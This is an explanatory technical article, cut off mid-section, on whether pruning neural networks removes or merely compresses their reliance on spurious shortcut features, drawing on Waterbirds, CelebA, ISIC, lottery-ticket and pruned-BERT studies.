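# Does pruning a neural network remove its reliance on shortcuts or only compress it?

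## What are shortcuts and pruning, and what could pruning do to a shortcut?

Pruning makes a trained neural network smaller by deleting parts of it. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a prediction through layers of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training adjusts the weights on labelled examples until most predictions are correct. A network for photographs may have tens of millions of weights. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) note in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* that practitioners often remove 80 to 90% of a network's weights without reducing its accuracy. The smaller network needs less storage and less energy to run.

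Accuracy in that sentence means accuracy on test examples from the same source as the training examples, and a network can score well on those by using the wrong cues. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) mentions the tench, a freshwater fish. Most pictures of it in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, show a fisherman holding it up, so a network can get "tench" right by detecting the fisherman. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The fisherman is a spurious feature, or shortcut, meaning a cue that goes with the label in the training data but has no causal connection to it. The shape of the fish is a core feature, which still predicts the label in pictures from other sources.

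A spurious feature in the data does harm only when the model relies on it, as *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) points out. Networks often rely on spurious features because they tend to be easy to learn, and a feature that agrees with the label nearly all the time is enough to reduce training error. If a network uses some weights for the shortcut and others for the core feature, deleting weights could shift its reliance toward either one or leave the balance unchanged.

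### Waterbirds and its four groups

Researchers commonly measure shortcuts on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (open ocean or a lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so a network could classify 95% of the images correctly from the background alone. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the background doesn't help.

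Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. The background agrees with the label in two of them (bias-aligned examples) and disagrees in the other two (bias-conflicting examples). The table shows how many training images each group has and how often a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, classified each group correctly. The accuracies are from *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, in which Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained the network on data with this 95-to-5 split.

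| Group | Training images | ResNet-18 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 78% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 46% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 91% |

The test used the same birds on both backgrounds, so the drop in waterbird accuracy from 91% on water to 46% on land comes from the background alone. The flip rate is the fraction of test inputs whose predicted class changes when only the spurious feature changes. It is at least 45% for waterbirds and at least 21% for landbirds, and could be higher because some predictions may have changed from wrong to right, offsetting part of the drop. The same network trained on data with no link between bird and background was 98% accurate on both landbird groups, and 84% and 83% accurate on the two waterbird groups.

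The lowest figure in the right-hand column, 46%, is the worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy can hide this failure almost completely. The two bias-conflicting groups make up 240 of the 4,795 training images, so a network that got all of them wrong and everything else right would still score 95% on data with the same mix. Sagawa and colleagues reported 97.3% average and 60.0% worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family. That network had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but had learned little from the bias-conflicting images that carried over to new birds.

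Figures for "average accuracy" on Waterbirds may not be comparable, because the term can mean a plain average over the balanced test set or an average that weights each group by its share of the training data, as Sagawa and colleagues computed it. The ResNet-18 in the table scores 84% by the plain average and about 96% by the weighted one.

Baseline worst-group accuracy also varies widely before pruning. For an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 with ImageNet pre-training, Sagawa and colleagues report 60.0%, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) report 68.8% in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, and Kirichenko and colleagues report 74.9%. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after a single pass through the data, they got 6.7%. A pruned network's worst-group accuracy therefore means little unless compared with that of the dense (unpruned) network it came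 from.

Another weakness of Waterbirds is that ImageNet training already provides much of what a network needs for the task. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, fitted a new last layer on balanced bird images, and reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy. Success on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a method improves what networks learn.

CelebA, another commonly used dataset, consists of celebrity portraits. The usual task is to tell blond hair from dark, and gender is the spurious feature because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8% average accuracy and 41.1% worst-group accuracy on it.

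The ISIC archive holds photographs of skin lesions. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues found coloured calibration patches in 46% of its benign images and none of its malignant ones (*Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, 2021). The patches come from a study of moles in children, according to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), and *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) still uses them as a shortcut test.

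### How pruning works

*Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (Renda, Frankle and Carbin, 2020) describes the standard way to prune a network: train it to completion, score every weight, and delete the weights with the lowest scores. Accuracy usually drops after the deletion, so the remaining weights are retrained. Pruning and retraining are repeated until the network is small enough.

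The most common score is the weight's absolute value. Magnitude pruning uses this score on the reasoning that a weight close to zero contributes little to the sums it enters. Pruning produces a mask, a list with a one for each weight kept and a zero for each weight removed, and multiplying the weights by the mask gives the pruned network. The magnitude score makes no reference to backgrounds, patches or groups. Other methods train the mask, so pruning can be aimed at a particular shortcut.

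Deleting single weights reduces the number of parameters but leaves the layers' dimensions unchanged, so ordinary hardware may not run the network any faster until a large fraction of the weights is gone. Structured pruning deletes whole units, such as neurons, attention heads, layers, or filters, which are the small pattern detectors in an image network. This leaves a smaller ordinary network that can run faster right away. Renda and colleagues scored each filter by its norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The difference could matter for shortcuts because structured pruning has to keep or delete the whole of a filter that responds to both feathers and water, while single-weight pruning can delete some of its weights and keep the rest.

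Pruning can happen all at once (one-shot) or in rounds (iterative). A typical round removes 20% of the remaining weights, so ten rounds leave about 11% of the original weights. Iterative pruning usually reaches higher sparsity (the share of weights removed) at the same accuracy, but it takes more compute because every round includes retraining.

Gradual magnitude pruning instead prunes the network during training. Zhu and Gupta proposed it in *To prune, or not to prune* (2017). Their schedule raises the sparsity from an initial value, usually zero, to a target in many small steps. Whether a step came every 100 or every 1,000 training updates made almost no difference to the final network. The schedule prunes fast at first, when the network has the most redundancy, and slows down as the redundancy runs out (*Efficient Neural Networks for Tiny Machine Learning*, 2023). On the way to 87.5% sparsity,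 one image network's accuracy nearly collapsed, then recovered almost as quickly with further training.

Renda and colleagues compared three ways to retrain a pruned network. Fine-tuning continues from the final weights at a small, fixed learning rate (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights). Weight rewinding resets the surviving weights to their values from earlier in training and repeats the original training schedule from that point. Learning-rate rewinding keeps the final weights and repeats only the schedule, which begins with larger updates. Both rewinding methods gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning, and learning-rate rewinding did at least as well as weight rewinding throughout. With learning-rate rewinding, a ResNet-50 pruned to about one sixth of its original size kept its full ImageNet accuracy.

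Retraining can improve a network's accuracy as well as repair the damage from pruning. Jin and colleagues ran the iterative procedure on VGG-16, another standard image network, with the same extra training and learning rates but without deleting any weights. The unpruned network's test error matched that of the pruned networks until those had only about 1% of their weights left. So over most of that range, the longer training produced the accuracy gain that people had credited to the network's smaller size. Jin and colleagues measured ordinary test error and did not study shortcuts, but if a pruned network relies less on the background than the dense network it came from, either the deleted weights or the extra training could be the cause.

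Some researchers also use "pruning" to mean dropping training examples from a dataset, or dropping tokens (the pieces of text or image that a model reads) from a long input. Neither operation deletes any of the network's weights.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

For a long time, pruned networks were hard to train from scratch, so people had to train the large network first and prune it afterwards. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) argued that the difficulty came from the starting weights. They hypothesized that a dense network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, when trained alone from the same starting weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

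Let θ₀ be the starting weights, and suppose the dense network reaches test accuracy *a* after *j* steps. The hypothesis is that there is a mask *m*, with far fewer ones than the network has weights, such that the network starting from *m* ⊙ θ₀ (each weight times its mask entry) reaches accuracy *a′* ≥ *a* after *j′* ≤ *j* steps.

To find a ticket, Frankle and Carbin trained the dense network, deleted the smallest weights, and reset the remaining weights to their values in θ₀, usually repeating this over many rounds. On small networks for handwritten digits and tiny photographs, the tickets were 10 to 20% of the original size or less. As a control, they kept the mask but drew new random starting weights. Those networks learned more slowly and lost accuracy after much less pruning, so the pattern of connections alone could not explain the result.

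The original version failed on deeper networks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, made it work by rewinding the surviving weights to their values from 0.1% to 7% of the way through training, instead of to their initial values. With rewinding to pass 6 of 90 through ImageNet, 80% of a ResNet-50's weights could be removed without reducing its accuracy. That paper later became part of *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), which looks for the point in training from which two copies of a network can be trained with different random noise and still end up in the same connected region of low error.

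Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, then showed that even large networks can be rewound to their initial weights if the training method is stable enough. They concluded from their experiments that the tickets retrain to the same regions the dense network had already reached, and that nobody could have found the tickets without training the dense network first. A 2024 overview by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, still lists efficiency and scale among the open problems.

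The hypothesis concerns test accuracy on data like the training data, not which features a ticket uses. On Waterbirds, a ticket could match its parent's 97% accuracy by relying on the background just as heavily. If Maene and colleagues are right, this is a realistic possibility, because the mask comes from a dense network that had already learned the shortcut.

### Using a feature and merely holding it

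Reliance is how much a model's predictions change when the spurious feature changes and the core feature stays the same. Nauta and colleagues measured it by editing ISIC photographs. Pasting a coloured patch into the malignant images changed the classifier's prediction from "malignant" to "benign" for 69.5% of them, and the share of cancers it detected fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. Filling the same spot with plain skin had no such effect.

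The opposite edit, painting the patch out of benign images, changed the prediction to "malignant" for 21.1% of them, so the same network can have quite different flip rates for the two edits. The flip rate is also a coarse measure because it counts only predictions that cross the threshold. Removing the patch moved the scores of 99.7% of the benign images towards "malignant", but most stayed below the threshold.

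A network encodes a feature if its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to a prediction, contain information about that feature, whether or not the prediction uses it. Kirichenko and colleagues showed how much reliance and encoding can differ. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and got a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on normal test images. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 93.7%. The network had learned to recognise the birds about as well as one trained without the shortcut, but in the normal images the background was outweighing the bird. They found that the network's score for a whole picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

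A further experiment used composite images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. When the digit agreed with the label in every training image, the network's accuracy on the worst group was 0%, but a simple classifier fitted to its activations could still recover the coat or the dress with high accuracy. In the hardest pairing, which put photographs of cars and trucks below the digit, the classifier could recover the core feature well only if the training data included some images whose digit disagreed with the label.

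This is the idea behind deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only a network's last layer on data balanced across groups. In Kirichenko and colleagues' main experiments, DFR raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%.

A network can also encode a spurious feature without using it. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained one classifier on ordinary skin images and another on images in which 40% of the melanomas carried an artificial microscope-lens artifact. When shown pictures with the artifact, both networks encoded it in their early layers, as expected of any network that processes the whole picture. In the network trained on ordinary images, it faded out a few layers before the output, while in the other it took up a large share of the final layers.

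Researchers often detect encoding with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a feature from the activations. On the clean network, a probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to an artifact that was absent from the network's training data. The figure rose as Rane and colleagues made the artifact coincide with melanoma more often in the test images. The probe was picking up a correlation in those images, so a positive probe result on a pruned network is poor evidence that the network still relies on the shortcut.

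DFR itself gives an example of reliance falling while encoding persists. Le and colleagues (2025) applied it to a ResNet-18 on ISIC, and worst-group accuracy rose from 37% to 71%. DFR had set 80% of the last layer's weights to zero, so it was effectively a form of pruning. Yet the neurons that remained in use responded to the coloured patches about as much as before. On average, 39% of the image region that a neuron responded to lay on the patch, compared with 40% before DFR. The heatmaps behind these percentages are imprecise, but they are consistent with a network that has stopped relying on the patch and still encodes it.

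### Three possible outcomes

After pruning a biased network, we can compare it with the original dense network, using flip rate and group accuracy together to determine which of three outcomes occurred.

| Outcome | Flip rate | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Falls | Performance based on the core feature holds |
| Plain compression | Unchanged | About the same in every group |
| Amplification | Rises, or stays level while minority-group error rises | Worst-group accuracy usually falls |

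Neither measure is enough alone. The ResNet-18 from Le and colleagues correctly classified 91% of waterbirds on water and 46% on land. If pruning changed those figures to 88% and 85%, that would be removal. If it changed them to 50% and 46%, the gap between the backgrounds would shrink nearly as much, but only because the network had become worse at recognizing waterbirds. Similarly, a network that labels every image "landbird" has a flip rate of zero. Removal therefore requires core performance to hold.

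Worst-group accuracy can also mislead. Waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the training images, and if pruning makes a network worse at recognizing this rarer class on every background, worst-group accuracy will fall even though the network relies on the background no more than before. The table still lists this as amplification because the minority group loses accuracy either way, but the cause and remedy differ. Only the flip rate can distinguish this case from increased reliance on the background.

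By this definition, a shortcut is removed when the network stops relying on it, whether or not the network still encodes it. A pruned network may have stopped using the background but still carry it in its activations, as the ISIC network did after DFR. DFR works because a new last layer, fitted on balanced data, can shift weight from the background to the bird. Retraining after pruning normally uses the original data, in which the background predicts the correct label 95% of the time, so it could shift weight back to any background information that remains.

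## Why would removing weights change which features a network uses?

Pruning could change a network's reliance on a shortcut for several reasons, which predict different changes. A network with fewer weights has less capacity to memorise odd cases, so it might have to learn a feature that works for every group. The retraining after each round of pruning could also make the network rely more or less on the shortcut. Or the result might depend only on which weights happened to be small and so were pruned.

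### Fewer weights, less memorising

The argument from size comes from a follow-up to the Waterbirds paper, *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and upweighted the minority groups so that each group counted equally in the training loss. On Waterbirds, one waterbird on land therefore counted as much as 62 landbirds on land.

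For CelebA, they varied the width of a ResNet-10 (the number of filters per layer) from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed the output of a fixed, pre-trained ResNet-18 through 1 to 10,000 random projections and fitted a simple classifier on top. The table gives the error on the worst group of test images.

| Dataset | Training | Best small model | Models large enough to fit every training image |
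|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Minority groups upweighted | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | Minority groups upweighted | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| CelebA | Ordinary | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | About 44% | About 44% |

Average error fell as model size increased in every case. Worst-group error rose with model size only under upweighting, and under ordinary training it was high at every size.

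One explanation is based on how many images a network must memorise to use each feature. A network that uses the background must memorise only the exceptions, the images whose background doesn't match the bird, which are 5% of the images on Waterbirds. A network that uses the bird's shape must memorise every bird it misclassifies by shape. Using the background therefore requires less memorising if the network would misclassify more than about 5% of the birds by shape. A large network has the capacity for either solution, and training favours the one that requires less memorising. A small network cannot memorise the exceptions, and upweighting penalises errors on them heavily, so it has to use the bird.

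Simulated data supported this account. With 3,000 examples, 90% of them bias-aligned, the best small model had 28.5% worst-group error and the largest models had about 55%. Large models did best when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut with noise or made aligned and conflicting examples equally common. Small models did better only if the shortcut was at least as clear a signal as the core feature.

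They also proved a version for a linear model that has one core feature, one shortcut and *N* noise features, which it can use to memorise individual examples. When *N* is large, training converges to the solution with the smallest squared weights, ‖*w*‖², among those that fit all *n* training examples. Using only the shortcut, some solution satisfies

‖*w*‖² ≤ *a* + *b* · *n*_min,

where *n*_min is the number of minority examples and *a* and *b* are constants. Every solution that uses only the core feature has

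‖*w*‖² ≥ *c* · *n*

for another constant *c*, because the core feature is noisy and the model must memorise a fixed fraction of all the examples. If minority examples are rare enough, the shortcut wins. The theorem puts worst-group error at 2/3 or more for large *N*, and below 1/4 for an upweighted model with no noise features. But it assumes at most one minority example in 2,001, while Waterbirds has one in 20.

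If large networks rely on shortcuts because doing so leaves fewer examples to memorise, they should do well once the majority groups shrink. Sagawa and colleagues discarded majority images until all four CelebA groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on those images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on the full dataset.

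These results give little reason to expect ordinary pruning to remove a shortcut. Retraining after pruning normally uses the plain training loss, and network size made no difference under that loss. Pruned networks are also not very small compared with the networks in these experiments. The number of weights in a convolutional layer grows with the square of its width, so a width-96 network at 90% sparsity has about as many weights as a dense width-30 network. The best CelebA network had width 1 and thousands of times fewer weights than the largest.

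### When larger networks do better

Upweighting minority groups requires group labels, which are often missing. Pham, Chan and colleagues therefore studied model size under ordinary training in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021). They varied the depth and width of ResNets, VGG networks and BERT, a language model, and started some from pre-trained weights and others from random ones.

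Larger models never had higher worst-group error in these settings. Among pre-trained models, size helped on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are a shortcut for "contradiction". A pre-trained ResNet-152 had about 18% lower worst-group error on Waterbirds than a pre-trained ResNet-18. Size made almost no difference on CelebA or for networks trained from scratch.

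This is consistent with the 2020 experiments, which also found no harm from size under ordinary training. Pham and colleagues added the finding that size helps pre-trained models. If that benefit comes from the richer features of a large pre-trained network, pruning could lose some of it.

Class balance also affects whether larger models do better. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pre-trained models with 3.4 to 101 million parameters after balancing the classes, which requires no group labels. With the right balancing method, larger models gained up to 12 points of worst-group accuracy, even among models that fitted every training example. With the wrong method or no balancing, extra size either had no effect or lowered worst-group accuracy. When they reran Pham and colleagues' ResNets, class balancing made extra size much more useful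 on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it raised accuracy at every size but didn't change how accuracy varied with size.

So a larger network can have higher or lower worst-group error than a smaller one, depending on the loss, the class balance and the pre-training. These models were all trained at their final size, whereas a pruned network starts as a large one that has already learned the shortcut, and it can differ from a network trained at the smaller size from the start.

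### Size against extra training

Jin and colleagues trained a series of dense networks, each 80% as wide as the one before, and compared them with pruned networks that had similar numbers of weights. On ordinary data, the pruned networks had lower test error on four of five benchmarks. The extra training accounts for that advantage, as their control without weight removal had shown.

The results changed when some of the training images had random wrong labels. Extra training without pruning now did worse than pruning in 9 of 13 settings, and for VGG-16 the gap was between 3.6 and 34.2 percentage points. Making the network narrower came within 2.1 points of pruning, so the smaller size accounted for most of pruning's benefit here. A dense VGG-16 fitted the wrong labels almost as closely as the right ones, while the best pruned version did not fit most of the wrong ones.

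How much a network memorises also depends on sparsity. Jin and colleagues ranked training examples by their influence on training, measured by how far the network's early predictions were from the labels. At 93% sparsity, a VGG-16 trained on clean data fitted the most influential examples better than the dense network did, but at 99% it fitted them worse.

Bias-conflicting examples partly resemble mislabelled ones. In a picture of a waterbird on land, the background points to one class and the label to the other, as in a picture of a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird. If the comparison holds, a moderately pruned network should fit the bias-conflicting images at least as well as the original network, and an extremely sparse one should fail to fit them. Jin and colleagues did not test this on data with a known shortcut.

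No longer fitting those images need not raise test error if the network had only memorised them. It does more harm if the network was learning the core feature from them, as happened with the exceptions in Kirichenko and colleagues' car-and-truck images.

Jin and colleagues concluded from their results that pruning harms particular groups of examples only at fairly high sparsity, and that the cause is the network's smaller size in general. Other researchers explain uneven damage by the gradients and curvature of each group's loss.

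Another difficulty with treating pruning as regularisation (any pressure towards simpler solutions) is that some regularisation can make a model rely on a shortcut more. A common form, which penalises the sum of squared weights, can have this effect. Suppose a core feature and a shortcut always agree. A weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the shortcut gives a penalty of 1² = 1. Weights of 0.5 on each give the same output with a penalty of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so the penalty pushes the model towards using both.

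Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyzed how a penalty affects reliance on spurious features in linear regression. They measured reliance by replacing the core feature with an unrelated one, such as a boat with a truck, and checking whether the output still followed the label that originally went with the background. Without a penalty, and with enough data, the model did not rely on the background on average. As the penalty grew, reliance rose from zero, then eventually fell as the whole output shrank. They proved that, under conditions that standard datasets meet, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test error lies in the range where reliance is still rising.

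They also showed that a very wide network with random, fixed first-layer weights behaves like penalised regression even without an added penalty. Sagawa and colleagues, by contrast, found that a stronger penalty reduced worst-group error in large models trained with minority groups upweighted. We therefore can't predict what pruning does to the shortcut just from knowing that it regularises the network.

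### An invented example

The following invented example concerns individual weights. A model predicts a label from a core feature *c* and a shortcut *s*, and each of the three is either +1 or −1. The core feature always matches the label, and the shortcut matches it in 95% of cases. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts the sign of the sum. "Minority" means the 5% of cases in which the shortcut is wrong.

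In case (a), the shortcut has weight 1.5 and the core feature has weight 1.0. When the two disagree, the shortcut outweighs the core feature by 0.5 and the prediction is wrong. Pruning the smaller weight removes the core feature but changes no predictions.

In case (b), the model has four copies of the shortcut, each with weight 0.4, and one core feature with weight 1.0. Together the copies contribute 1.6, so they outweigh the core feature. Pruning every weight below 0.5 deletes all four copies and leaves a model that is always right.

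Case (c) swaps the roles, so the core feature has the four copies and the shortcut has the single weight of 1.0. The model begins with perfect accuracy, but the same pruning rule leaves it with only the shortcut.

| Case | Average accuracy, before → after | Minority accuracy, before → after | Flip rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Shortcut 1.5, core 1.0 | 95% → 95% | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
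| (b) Shortcut 4 × 0.4, core 1.0 | 95% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% |
| (c) Shortcut 1.0, core 4 × 0.4 | 100% → 95% | 100% → 0% | 0% → 100% |

Case (a) is only compression as measured by flip rate and group accuracy, but it prevents DFR from fixing the network later. Before pruning, DFR could have raised the core feature's weight above the shortcut's and made every prediction correct. After pruning, no core information is left, so no last layer can do better than chance on an unbiased test set.

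Two small changes show how little these outcomes depend on the features themselves. Suppose the four shortcut weights in case (b) belong to one filter and the core weight to another. Structured pruning removes the filter with the smaller norm, so it deletes the core feature (norm 1.0) and keeps the shortcut (norm 1.6), whereas single-weight pruning deleted the shortcut from the same model.

If the shortcut in case (a) instead has a value of +3 or −3 and a weight of 0.5, it still contributes 1.5, so the model makes the same predictions as before. But the shortcut now has the smaller weight, and pruning that weight raises minority accuracy from 0% to 100%.

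A weight's magnitude does not indicate whether its feature is spurious. The result of magnitude pruning depends on how each feature is spread over the weights and how large its inputs are. In a real network, which computes its features from pixels, retraining could also rebuild a deleted shortcut.

### Why networks learn the shortcut first

How a real network learned the two features partly determines which of the three cases it resembles. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-layer network trained in the usual way, by small updates on batches of examples. The core feature in their data is whether two inputs differ (XOR), so neither input alone predicts the label. The shortcut is a third input that usually equals the label.

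They proved that the network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. Their full result is that when bias-conflicting examples become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on bias-aligned examples and 0% on bias-conflicting ones. This happens even with enough training data that the network would have learned the core feature without the shortcut.

The shortcut holds back the core feature because training learns from errors, and the shortcut removes most of them. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derived the size of this effect in a simplified setting. Let λ be the share of examples in which the shortcut matches the label. A network that has learned only the shortcut gives the shortcut's answer a probability of λ. The remaining error is 1 − λ on the aligned examples and λ on the conflicting ones, so the average error is

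λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ).

An untrained network gives each class a probability of one half, so its error is 0.5 on every example. The shortcut therefore multiplies the gradient for the core feature by 4λ(1 − λ). In Waterbirds, where λ is 0.95, this factor is 0.19, so the core feature gets about a fifth of the training signal it would get without the shortcut.

In Qiu and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, networks learned the core feature more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or the correlation was stronger. When the two features were built up in similar steps, the network learned them at the same time rather than learning the shortcut first. Qiu and colleagues also noted that neurons devoted to the shortcut take up capacity, so a small network may never learn the core feature, which is the opposite of what the memorising argument predicts.

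Another explanation is that networks learn a feature faster when it accounts for more of the variation in the data. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, used the neural tangent kernel, a function that describes how an update on one example changes the output on another. The kernel splits the network's output into components, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ that sets how fast training fits it. The error in a component shrinks as e^(−ηλᵢt), where η is the learning rate and *t* is time, so doubling λᵢ halves the time needed. In their linear networks, shortcuts shared by most of the training examples had the largest eigenvalues. They found the same pattern in small nonlinear networks, and on Waterbirds the leading components concentrated on the background.

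*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) similarly reports that, for handwritten digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time, the two directions of greatest variation in the raw images mainly reflected colour.

Lim and colleagues also found that shortcuts keep a large influence after training has finished. In the simplest version of their model, the final weight on a feature is

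*w* = π*m* / (*v* + π*m*²),

where π is the share of examples with that feature, *m* is the feature's size and *v* is the random variation among examples. The feature contributes *w* × *m* to the output. With π = 0.5 and *v* = 1, raising *m* from 1 to 4 lowers the weight from 0.33 to 0.22 but raises the contribution from 0.33 to 0.89. A prominent background could therefore dominate the predictions through fairly small weights, as the rescaled shortcut did in the invented example. Magnitude pruning would then tend to delete it early.

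The two-layer results suggest the reverse. All inputs in those networks have the same size, so an influential feature needs large weights. When the correlation was strong, Qiu and colleagues found that the shortcut's weights stayed large long after the network had learned the core feature, even with regularisation. Magnitude pruning would tend to keep such a shortcut, as in case (a). In simulations by LaBonte and Muthukumar with more bias-conflicting examples, the core feature's weights overtook the shortcut's, so the core feature would be more likely to survive pruning. Nobody pruned the networks in these studies, so these are predictions based on weight size.

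### Where the two features sit

Pruning can separate two features only if they depend on different weights. Qiu and colleagues found that they largely do. In their artificial tasks, the neurons split into two groups, one for each feature. For image networks, they retrained the last layer once to predict the core feature and once to predict the shortcut, and few neurons had large weights both times. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations produced a similar split when bias-conflicting examples were not too rare. Methods that learn a mask to remove a shortcut rely on this kind of separation.

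A shortcut can be spread across a network's layers. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) divided four types of image network into six blocks of layers each. They trained some blocks on data with a shortcut and the others on data without it, then measured how much each block contributed to the loss of accuracy on clean images. No single block accounted for the whole loss. Early layers mainly encoded the shortcut, and later layers mainly lost the core feature. Pruning one layer is therefore unlikely to remove a shortcut, and heavy pruning of the later layers could remove core information that is already weak there.

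Memorised exceptions seem to depend on fewer neurons than other examples. *FairDropout* (2025) tested this on CelebA by switching off neurons until a prediction changed, and reports that minority-group examples needed fewer switched off than others. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) likewise traces the memorising of minority examples to a very small set of neurons, and reports that ranking neurons by magnitude located them effectively. If these neurons are among the largest in magnitude, ordinary magnitude pruning would spare them at first. The network would keep its memorised exceptions, and with them its low training error, while still relying on the shortcut for new images.

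Networks also differ in where they encode a shortcut. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's fine-tuned models, dataset and architecture explained 87% of this variation. A pruning result from a ResNet on Waterbirds may therefore not hold for another architecture, or even for the same ResNet on CelebA.

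## Does ordinary pruning reduce reliance on a known shortcut?

Testing this question directly requires a dataset with a known shortcut, a test set where the shortcut no longer predicts the label, and a pruning rule that doesn't use information about the shortcut. Researchers have run such tests on small image networks and on BERT, often as a control for their own methods.

### Deleting filters without retraining

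De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, tested the simplest case as a control for a method that trains a mask to avoid the shortcut. They used BiasedMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each of the ten digits has its own colour, which appears behind it in 99% of the training images but only 10% of the test images, so colour doesn't help on the test set. A network with four convolutional layers scored 88.9% on this test set, so it had learned a good deal about shape. When 99.9% of the training images had the matching colour, the same kind of network scored 10.0%, which is what it would get from colour alone.

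They removed whole filters from the trained network at a range of sparsities, either in random order or starting with the smallest norm (magnitude pruning). Random removal reduced accuracy quickly. Magnitude pruning reduced it more slowly, but the pruned network did not beat the dense one at any sparsity. Their trained mask found a better subnetwork that magnitude pruning missed, reaching 96.1% accuracy with about 21% of the parameters removed.

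De Moura Matos and colleagues did not fine-tune the pruned networks, so their control shows that deleting small filters doesn't improve a biased network by itself, but not what the usual retraining would do. The network rescales each filter's output using stored averages (batch normalisation), and deleting filters in one layer makes the averages in the next layer out of date. When they let these averages update during their own mask training, accuracy rose from 96.1% to 97.3%. On data with 99.7% matching colours, it rose from 90.8% to 94.0%. Some of the accuracy that magnitude pruning lost may therefore have been easy to recover, and the loss could have hidden a small shift away from colour. They also measured only accuracy on the unbiased test set, not the flip rate.

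They also trained a mask with the ordinary loss and no correction for colour. This gave 91.9% accuracy after removing 5.8% of the parameters, three points better than the dense network. However, they chose the best mask using an unbiased validation set, so the procedure did use some information about the shortcut. An earlier mask-training method, applied to the same biased training data, gave a subnetwork with only 80.6% accuracy.

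### Pruned BERT on tests that break the shortcut

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, did include training in the procedure. They pruned BERT-base, which has 109 million parameters, on three tasks:

- **MultiNLI:** decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Sentence pairs that share many words are usually entailments. The HANS test set has 30,000 artificial pairs in which this cue fails. For example, "The doctor advised the president" does not entail "The president advised the doctor."
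- **FEVER:** decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. The wording of the claim often gives away the answer. Two "symmetric" test sets of 712 examples each remove that cue.
- **QQP:** decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Shared words are again the shortcut, and the PAWS test sets break it, with 677 pairs from QQP and 8,000 from Wikipedia.

They removed the smallest weights during fine-tuning until the network reached the target sparsity. They trained every network for five passes through the data and averaged the results over three runs.

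To compare networks, they first computed how much accuracy each one lost on the shortcut-breaking test, as a fraction of its ordinary accuracy:

Δ = (ordinary accuracy − shortcut-breaking accuracy) / ordinary accuracy.

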